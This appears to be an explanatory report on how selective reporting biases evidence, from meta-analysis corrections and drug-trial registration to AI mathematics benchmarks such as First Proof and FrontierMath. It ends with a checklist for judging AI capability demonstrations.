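Small trials made the bias worse, because a small trial usually reaches significance only if its estimate is large. The typical group in a published trial had 484 people, compared with 10,006 in the units' trials. When DellaVigna and Linos applied the journals' publication filter to the units' nudges in a simulation, the average effect rose from 1.4 points to 2.4 with the units' sample sizes and to 3.4 with the journals'.

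A survey also asked academics and practitioners to predict the average effect of the units' nudges. The median academic expected 4.0 points, nearly three times the true figure, while the median practitioner expected 1.95. Academics probably relied more on journals, where the reported effects were much larger. They also had less practical experience, as only 18% had run five or more field experiments, compared with 54% of practitioners. The survey reached just 94 people in the two groups, through email lists and Twitter, so it is only suggestive evidence that missing results distort forecasts.

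### What published studies reveal by themselves

Most fields have no complete record of the studies conducted, so researchers look for signs of missing studies in the published ones. Their methods come from meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies of the same question. The main methods need an effect estimate and its standard error from each study.

A funnel plot charts each study's estimated effect against its precision. Large, precise studies should cluster near the true effect at the top, and small ones should scatter evenly to either side lower down, so the points form an upside-down funnel. If small studies with weak or negative results are missing, one side of the funnel has a gap. The trim-and-fill method fills the gap with imaginary studies. It removes unmatched studies from the fuller side, finds the centre of the rest, then puts the removed studies back with a mirror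 image of each. If the centre is at 3 points and an unmatched study found an effect of 11, the method adds a study with an effect of −5.

The funnel plot and trim-and-fill are still commonly used. *Driving factors of auditory category learning success* (2025), a meta-analysis of how people learn to sort sounds, applied both, along with a modern version of Rosenthal's count of the null results needed to overturn a conclusion. But a lopsided funnel can have causes other than unreported results. Researchers may plan a smaller study when they expect a larger effect, and if they are right, the funnel can be lopsided even when every result is published.

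A funnel plot can be symmetrical even when there is publication bias. Trim-and-fill assumes that studies go missing because their estimates are small, but journals may select more on statistical significance. Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta‐analyses*, simulated a literature in which significant positive results were ten times as likely as others to be published, and the funnel plot showed little sign of bias.

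Regression on standard errors fits a line through the same points and extends it to a hypothetical study with no chance error. This assumes that true effects are unrelated to study size. DellaVigna and Linos tried a version that used the smallest effect each trial could reliably detect, which is closely related to its standard error. The fitted line implies an effect of about 0.1 points for a perfectly precise journal trial, whereas their main model put the corrected journal average at 3.9 points. Both figures have wide margins of error, but a forecaster who ran only one correction would not have seen how much the result depended on the method.

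Selection models explicitly represent how a study's results affect its chance of publication. In Larry Hedges's 1992 version, that chance changes in steps at chosen significance levels. Suppose a literature has 40 significant studies with an average effect of 8 points and 10 equally precise null studies with an average of 1 point. The simple average is 6.6. If significant studies are ten times as likely to be published, each null study gets ten times the weight, and the corrected average is (40 × 8 + 100 × 1)/140, or 3.0.

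Estimating the ratio from the published studies is harder. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) gives two ways to do it. The first compares precise and imprecise studies, and assumes that true effects don't depend on precision and that publication depends only on how significant the result is. The second uses repeated experiments. If both experiments are equally precise and there is no selection, a significant original with an insignificant repeat should be as common as the reverse. If there are 30 pairs of the first kind and 3 of the second, significant results are ten times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. This method works only if researchers choose which studies to repeat without regard to how the repeats will turn out.

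Selection models are unreliable with few studies, and more than half of the meta-analyses in the Cochrane database probably have fewer than ten. The models' results can also depend on the assumed distribution of true effects. DellaVigna and Linos studied nudges, most of which had small effects, though a few had very large ones. They found that the usual normal distribution fitted these effects badly and would have biased the results even with a correction for selection, so they used a mixture of two normal distributions.

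Mathur and VanderWeele calculate how large the reporting ratio would have to be to change the conclusion, rather than estimating the ratio itself. For the extreme case of an unlimited ratio, they average only the studies that were not both significant and positive. In a set of 75 studies on violent video games and aggression, this lowered the correlation from 0.15 to 0.08, so even unlimited selection of this kind could not explain the whole result. The extreme case is much less useful for counts of successes. A null study still has a measured effect to average, but a failed attempt counts as zero, so an unlimited ratio always implies a success rate of zero.

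### Which ratios are plausible

The estimates from different fields vary widely:

| Source | What was compared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Franco and colleagues | Strong and null survey experiments | 3 |
| DellaVigna and Linos | Nudge trials with and without a significant result | 10 |
| Andrews and Kasy | Significant and insignificant results in experimental economics and psychology | Over 30 |
| Andrews and Kasy | Significant job losses from minimum wages and insignificant effects | About 3 |
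| Mathur and VanderWeele | Significant positive and other results in 58 large meta-analyses | 1.2 on average |

Andrews and Kasy also looked at studies of how deworming affects children's weight. In these studies, insignificant results seemed more likely to appear than significant ones, though the difference could have been due to chance. Ratios below 1 are therefore possible in research too.

The low average in the last row surprised Mathur and VanderWeele, and the 95th percentile of their ratios was only 3.5. They found preliminary evidence that meta-analyses avoid much of the bias by including results that papers report but don't emphasise, such as those in appendices. A forecaster who reads whole tables of results can reasonably assume a lower ratio than one who reads only headlines. None of these figures comes from company announcements, for which the ratio could easily be higher.

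Most of the tools in the previous section work poorly for AI demonstrations. A video of a robot folding a shirt has no standard error, and it can't be averaged with a video of another robot pouring coffee because the two don't measure the same effect. Demonstrations also have no significance threshold at which to look for a sudden drop in the number of results, and the number of attempts is unknown. A benchmark score does have a standard error, about 1.8 points for a score of 80% on 500 questions, but this reflects only chance in which questions were included, not the choice of which version or test to report.

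Repeating announced results is more promising, because it can reveal selective reporting without assuming that every result measures the same thing. If outsiders retest a random sample of companies' claimed improvements on fresh questions and most of the improvements shrink, the companies probably reported their results selectively. This method fails if the outsiders use the model less skilfully than the company did, since that would also lower the scores.

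### Shrinking the best result

When a forecaster picks the highest-scoring of several options, that option tends to fall short of its score, a problem Smith and Winkler (2006) named in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The remedy is shrinkage, which means moving each score towards the average for options of its kind.

When three options are equally good, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard errors. It falls to 0.54 when their true values are one standard error apart, a figure Smith and Winkler first gave as 0.22 and later fixed in a published correction (2007). At that separation, the decision-maker still picks the best option 73% of the time, even though the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average.

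Shrinkage uses the formula

adjusted score = average + λ × (score − average)

where λ is again the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality. Suppose AI tools of a certain kind save 15% of working time on average, and their true savings have a standard deviation of 10 points. Tool A saved 40% in a small trial with a standard error of 20 points. Tool B saved 30% in a large trial with a standard error of 5.

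| Tool | Measured saving | λ | Adjusted saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2 | 20% |
| B | 30% | 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8 | 27% |

Tool B is now the better choice. If both trials had been equally precise, shrinkage would have lowered the expected saving without changing the tools' ranking.

The formula doesn't include the number of options. If the tools' true savings are independent draws from the assumed range, the adjustment for A is the same whether A was the best of 3 or the best of 300, because a higher score already reflects the luckier draw. The correction therefore still works when a company hides how many versions it tried. But the forecaster needs the average and spread of true quality, and the best source for those is the scores of the losing versions, which the company also hides. Anyone who estimates the average from published winners will set it too high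 and shrink the scores too little.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, applies the same reasoning to decisions made in stages. A developer might choose between two designs for a battery's chemistry, then for its casing, then for its production line, each time picking the one with the higher estimated value. Each choice may be sensible, but a forecast that uses those estimates will overvalue the whole project.

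Corrections can also make estimates worse. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several methods on simulated experiments and found that none was always best. Choosing the winner on one part of the data and estimating its value on another worked best when the options were nearly equal. When one option was far better, the raw score was more accurate than the corrected ones. Corrections also tend to make estimates noisier, which can leave a firm unable to tell whether a new product beats the old one.

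### Attempts that are still under way

A censored case is one that has not succeeded yet, so its final outcome is unknown. Forecasters often leave such cases out, which makes success look faster and more certain than it is. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, includes these cases by counting the time each has gone without success.

Suppose ten teams start work on a new device. Four succeed, after 2, 3, 4 and 5 years, and the other six are still trying after 10. The successful teams took 3.5 years on average. But all ten teams together spent 74 years trying and had four successes, a success rate of 5.4% per team per year. If that rate stayed constant, half of the teams would succeed within about 13 years.

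Counting the six unfinished teams as censored assumes they were no different from other teams that had worked equally long. If a team gave up because its design was hopeless, it failed, and counting it as censored would make the estimated eventual success rate too high.

AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier estimator to estimate how long notable mathematical conjectures stay open. It found conjectures on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when mathematicians posed and resolved them, and updated the list in 2020. The estimator calculates, for each age, the share of open conjectures that stayed open a little longer, and multiplies these shares together. A conjecture posed 50 years ago and still open counts for its first 50 years and then drops out of the calculation. The fitted curve had a half-life of 117 years, which AI Impacts rounds to about 100.

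The curve includes open problems, but only those that people remember. AI Impacts notes that an old conjecture may be more likely to be remembered if somebody solved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short. Conjectures may also become famous because they are hard, which would make the estimate too long for ordinary problems. Survival analysis can't correct either bias, because the forgotten conjectures are not in the data.

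The forecast would have been wrong even with a complete list. If open conjectures have a half-life of 117 years, about 0.3 out of 100 should be solved in six months. djbinder counted 32 solutions among the 100 most-discussed problems in the six months to early December 2026. The two lists differ, but that can't explain a roughly 100-fold gap.

The assumption of a constant rate failed. The Kaplan–Meier curve arranges conjectures by age, as if a problem's chance of being solved depended on how long it had been open. In 2026 that chance rose for old and new problems alike because the solvers had changed. Years are also a poor measure of effort when the solver is software. Leech and colleagues report that the average solution among OpenAI's October results used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

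A better forecast splits the rate at which problems are solved into the number of serious attempts per problem each year and the chance that each attempt succeeds. If both rise tenfold, the yearly rate rises about a hundredfold while it is still small. Forecasters can't predict such a change from past solution dates, but tests of new models can give some warning.

A forecaster should not treat the pace of late 2026 as a new constant either. At that pace, the half-life is about 11 months, which would leave about 31 of the other 68 problems open after another year. The true number could be higher, because the remaining problems are probably harder, or lower, because the models are still improving.

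### Adjusting a forecast step by step

In a hypothetical example, a retailer wants to know whether an AI agent installed in 2027 will be handling refunds without human checks six months later. It will install the agent if the chance is above 50%. A search finds 40 companies that report success and 10 that report failure.

1. **Decide whether the question is about existence or a rate.** The retailer wants to know its own chance of success, so it needs a rate.

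2. **Check what the reports count as success.** In 8 of the 40 successes, an employee still approves every refund. These are failures under the retailer's definition, which leaves 32 successes. Companies that installed the agent less than six months ago are censored, so the retailer leaves them out for now, but it counts any that have already abandoned the agent as failures.

3. **Apply several reporting ratios.** With a ratio of 5, the 10 openly reported failures stand for 50. The 8 disguised failures stand only for themselves, because they came to light as successes. The corrected rate is 32/(32 + 50 + 8), or 36%.

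4. **Weight the ratios.** The retailer gives 5 a weight of one half, since it lies between the figures for survey experiments and nudges. It gives 20 a weight of one quarter because sellers wrote many of the reports, and 1 a weight of one quarter because unhappy customers also complain in public.

5. **Allow for newer systems.** The reports describe last year's agents. An independent test ran both years' agents on the same refund cases and found that the odds of success had doubled, so the retailer doubles the odds for each ratio.

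| Reporting ratio | Weight | Success rate for last year's agents | Success rate for new agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 78% |
| 5 | 50% | 36% | 52% |
| 20 | 25% | 13% | 24% |
| Weighted average | | 37% | 52% |

The first of the two main corrections, for hidden and disguised failures, lowers the estimate from 80% to 37%. The second, for better agents, raises it to 52%. A retailer that made only the first correction would reject the agent, and one that made neither would be far too confident.

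An estimate of 52% is too close to 50% to settle the decision. The chance falls below 50% if the reporting ratio is above 5.6, so the retailer most needs to know that ratio. Another 50 published case studies would add little information about it. If the retailer could survey 20 companies chosen at random from the sellers' past customer lists, and all of them answered, it could estimate the success rate for last year's agents without guessing a reporting ratio, with a margin of error of about 22 points either way.

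## Collecting evidence in which failures stay visible

The retailer did not need to guess a reporting ratio because the sellers' customer lists included companies whose installations had failed. Researchers can create a similar list by declaring their studies or test problems in advance and then reporting what happened to each one. Medicine has done this the longest and has the best evidence on how much difference it makes.

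### Antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to submit its trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including the main outcome and how it will analyse the data. The FDA's files therefore cover trials that no journal published. In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA drug reviewer, and his colleagues used those files to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

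| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have counted 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%. The true figure was 38 out of 74, or 51%. Unpublished trials account for about half of the gap. If all 14 published failures had been reported as failures, 73% of the published trials would have looked positive. The rest of the gap came from the 11 papers that presented a failed trial as a success, often by emphasising another result instead of the planned main outcome.

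In 2022 Turner and others repeated the exercise for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials were published in journals. Of the other 15, seven appeared as failures, two appeared as successes and six stayed unpublished. The success rate was therefore 71% in the journals, compared with 50% across all the trials. Selective publication and reporting multiplied the apparent odds of success by 2.4, compared with about 15 for the older drugs.

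Between the two groups of trials, the United States opened a public trial register, leading journals began refusing to publish unregistered trials, and Congress required companies to post many of their results. The timing suggests that these rules helped. But 30 trials is a small sample, and embarrassment over the first study may also have changed behaviour.

Many researchers have not followed the rules. In 2020, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues examined 4,209 trials whose results had to be posted under American law. Results were posted within the one-year deadline for 41% of them, and at all for 64%. Researchers can also change a registered trial's outcomes without disclosing it. When Ben Goldacre's COMPare project checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their plans, only nine needed no correction. Compliance has also been poor in economics. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams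 (2025), in *Reproducibility*, cite a check of one economics journal that required authors to archive their data, in which only 68 of 266 articles had the required entry.

These compliance rates are poor, but outsiders could calculate them only because a register or rule had established what should have been there. Nobody can calculate the equivalent rate for robot demonstrations.

### Do registered reports test riskier ideas?

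A registered report is a paper that a journal accepts based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. Reviewers judge the question and the method, and the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are. This removes the main reason for dropping a null result. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary papers. Lee reports that 96% of the 152 ordinary papers had positive results, against 44% of the 71 registered reports.

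If the registered reports and ordinary papers had tested equally plausible hypotheses, ordinary publishing would be multiplying the odds of a positive result by about 31. That is close to Andrews and Kasy's estimate of over 30 for experimental economics and psychology. But researchers choose the format, and those who expect a null result gain the most from a registered report's guaranteed publication. In addition, more than half of the registered reports were replications, which researchers often carry out because they doubt the original finding.

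Replications explain little of the gap, since about half of the registered reports on new questions were positive. It is harder to rule out that registered reports tested riskier hypotheses. If the hypotheses in ordinary papers are right 70% of the time, ordinary publishing multiplies the odds by about 10 instead of 31. The figure would fall to 3, as in the archive of survey experiments, only if ordinary hypotheses were right 89% of the time. That is hard to believe when only about 36 of 100 repeated studies in the field held up. Riskier hypotheses probably explain some of the difference, but bias probably explains more.

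AI research has barely tried preregistration. The NeurIPS conference held workshops for preregistered studies in 2020 and 2021, but Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams wrote in 2025 that AI venues did not require preregistration. Researchers could also cheat easily, because a team can often run a machine-learning experiment in an afternoon and register it the next day. Organisers of AI tests have had more success setting the problems in advance and running the systems themselves.

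### First Proof

In First Proof, mathematicians give AI systems ten research problems whose solutions they have found but not yet published. In the first round, in February 2026, anyone could try the problems for a week, and the organisers neither supervised nor graded the attempts. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), disclosing that staff had sometimes suggested which strategies the model should retry. Scientific American reported that companies' internal efforts vastly outperformed their public models. Outsiders could not tell how much of the gap came from better models and how much from human help.

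The organisers therefore ran the next round themselves, under rules described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Each of the four systems received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer without human help. Entrants had to let the organisers publish their code, outputs and logs. The problem-setters wrote down beforehand how hard each problem was and what was new about its solution. Expert referees then graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. The fortieth was missing because of a technical fault, which the organisers disclosed.

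Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. A company announcing its own results would have had little reason to mention that problem.

In the October round, each of the ten problems was solved by at least one of five systems. The best, an academic system called ProofCouncil, solved nine. It passes each problem between several commercial models and checks their work. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the other scores as seven, four, three and zero. The organisers had introduced negative marks for wrong answers, and Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined to answer five problems. It solved three of the other five, so its success rate is 60% of the problems it answered or 30% of all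 ten.

The results also depended on the budget. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, used directly, cost $36 for its seven correct solutions, or about $5 each. ProofCouncil, which uses the same model among others, cost $1,888, so its two additional solutions cost more than $900 each. A test with a $100 limit would have fairly shown what a mathematician can get cheaply, but understated what the models can do.

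Fixing a list in advance stops an entrant from dropping its failures, but the people who draw up the list also choose what to include. Before the second round, the organisers tried candidate problems on several leading models and discarded two, one of which followed immediately from a published result. The models had solved none of the ten that remained, which makes the set harder for AI than a random sample of similar problems would be. But the requirement that a human proof fit on eight pages makes it easier, since it excludes most of the hardest research. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026) notes that the second round also excluded Google's Aletheia because it allowed only publicly available models. Ten problems are also too few for a precise estimate, since nine successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%.

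### Open problems and random samples

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a collection of unsolved math problems, chosen so that a computer program can check proposed solutions. Epoch AI describes it as "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions to mathematics. When the collection launched in July 2026, Epoch AI said it had run leading models four times on each problem, with a limit of one million output tokens (roughly, word fragments) per run.

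Epoch AI does not give each model a percentage score, because it retires a problem once somebody solves it. A percentage would also be hard to interpret, because Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution its programs could accept, for example because the requested object does not exist. If AI had solved 10 of 50 problems, that would be 20% of the list but 22% to 33% of the solvable problems.

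Epoch AI has also changed the list, expanding it to 50 problems on 31 July 2026 and removing several for different reasons. The first problem AI solved, in March, was a question about hypergraphs. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* described it as a conjecture its proposer had tried several times to prove, but Epoch AI dropped it in July as not notable enough. Removing solved problems makes AI's record look worse, while removing problems that may be impossible makes it look better. In September, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for solutions in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone, and relabelled several problems.

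These changes may all be improvements, and a forecaster can allow for them because Epoch AI keeps a dated log of them. But on 27 June 2026 the site also stopped displaying failed AI attempts, which is harder to defend from a forecaster's point of view.

A random sample keeps researchers from hand-picking the problems. For *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) collected conjectures from recent mathematics papers and drew 200 at random, with no more than one from each paper. They gave each conjecture to GPT-5.6 Sol, then passed the unsolved ones to two stronger models in turn. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84% of these passed a check by another run of the same model. This left candidate answers for about half of the sample, and each conjecture typically cost $3 or less.

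Models of the same generation solved at most 3% of the hard Erdős conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, so the choice of problems can change a success rate by a factor of more than ten. Expert review, which Jenne and colleagues did not attempt, would remove some of the difference. When people reviewed the answers that Aletheia's checker had passed, they rejected most of them. Many of the new counterexamples were also standard objects that a specialist would try early, and some, such as a graph with a single point, seemed to exploit a condition that the authors had forgotten to state.

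### Hidden answers and failed variants

A public test loses value as its questions and answers spread into training data. Organisers can slow this by keeping some questions private. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to 28 of the 48 problems used to score models on the benchmark's hardest tier, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI holds back the other 20. If a company's model did much better on the 28 than on the 20, while rival models did equally well on both sets, leaked answers would be a likely explanation.

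Even when a test's answers are hidden, a team can submit hundreds of entries and keep the luckiest. Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, propose displaying the number of submissions next to each team's result. Their shared test is partly a response to the weak baselines that McGreivy and Hakim found. It scores every method on the same hidden data and gives 12 separate scores, for tasks such as forecasting from noisy or scarce measurements. A team whose method wins on clean data but fails on noisy data therefore can't report only the win.

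Published papers also contain failures that summaries leave out. A leaderboard usually takes only the best result from each paper. *MetaLead* (Timmer, Bölücü and Wan, 2026) went back to 43 machine-learning papers from which an earlier dataset had taken 295 best results, and recorded all 3,568 results they reported, including 1,919 for rival methods and 840 for variants of the papers' own methods. Readers can use the variants to check whether a method works in most versions or only in the one its authors promoted. But *MetaLead* can't recover experiments that researchers left out of their papers.

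Public logs of attempts could fill that gap. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers set their AI agents to work on 57,410 open mathematical problems, has a "Graveyard" page for "every attempt handed back, and why". In one day, agents took on 1,109 problems and produced proofs that passed a computer check for 357 of them, or 32%. Most of these proofs were of known results that nobody had yet translated into Lean, and the site counted no open problems as solved. It had been collecting proofs for only about a day, so the lack of solved problems is weak evidence about what the agents can do. But the example shows that a log needs to record what each attempt was for as well as whether it worked.

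### Who has to report attempts

Some evaluators now routinely report the number of tries. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, gives one score for a single run and another for problems solved in any of several runs. The difference can be large. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in one run and eight across two runs.

In its paper checklist, NeurIPS asks researchers whether the whole project used more computing power than the reported experiments, for example on experiments that failed. This comes close to asking how many experiments were run in total. But researchers can answer "no", and computing power is only a rough guide to the number of failures. STREAM, a voluntary standard proposed in 2025 for reports on dangerous biological and chemical capabilities, asks developers to state which versions of a model they tested, how they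 elicited its abilities and how many times they ran each test.

Companies mostly decide for themselves what to disclose. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it drew on public recommendations from an independent advisory group when it released its October results, but it withheld most of its prompts. Arena does not publish how many versions a company tried. In the cases Reuel and colleagues could compare, developers left out the basic settings needed to repeat their tests.

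The law requires little disclosure of this kind. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign it agree to tell the EU's AI Office how they ran their safety evaluations and to include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which are much better evidence than a demonstration the company has picked. But signing is voluntary, the full report goes to the regulator rather than the public, and the code covers severe risks, not claims that a product is useful. Neither the act nor the code requires a company to publish how many attempts it took to produce a video or a record score.

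Companies have good reasons to keep a full log secret, since it could help someone make a weapon, expose customers' data, or let a rival train its own model on the outputs. These are much weaker reasons to withhold the number of failed attempts than to withhold their contents. Reporting that a model succeeded in 2 of 40 attempts reveals very little about how it works. If even the count is sensitive, an outside evaluator could review the log and publish the success rate.

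### Questions to ask about a new demonstration

Until such reporting is normal, forecasters will have to ask for the missing information themselves. If they get no answer, they have reason to try a wider range of reporting ratios.

1. Does the forecast depend on whether the system can do this at all, or on how often it does? One sound proof settles the first. The retailer with refunds to process needed the second.

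2. How many attempts and versions were there? A robot that folds a shirt 2% of the time will probably manage it once in 100 tries, and Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

3. Who chose the tasks, and did they choose before seeing the results? AI solved 3% of one list of conjectures and produced candidate answers for half of another.

4. What counted as success, and who decided? Eleven failed antidepressant trials became successes in print, and most of Aletheia's correct answers were to questions that Erdős had not meant to ask.

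5. What was the alternative? A neural network that was 1,000 times faster than a badly chosen rival was only 7 times faster than a good one.

6. What help did the system get? Google's typed prompts explained the game that Gemini seemed to invent, and drivers took over from Tesla's car during test runs.

7. How much did it cost, and would a larger budget have changed the result? This matters most when the result is a failure, because weak elicitation can hide an ability that the model already has.

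8. Could the answer have been in the training data or the literature? Several "new" solutions to Erdős problems turned out to be years old.

9. What happened to the cases that are missing from the results? METR's programmers held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, which probably made AI look less useful than it was.

10. Is the tested system the one that people will use, and is it still current? Meta's ranked version of Llama 4 Maverick was not the one it released, while four models' accurate score of zero on FrontierMath Erdős no longer held for the next model.
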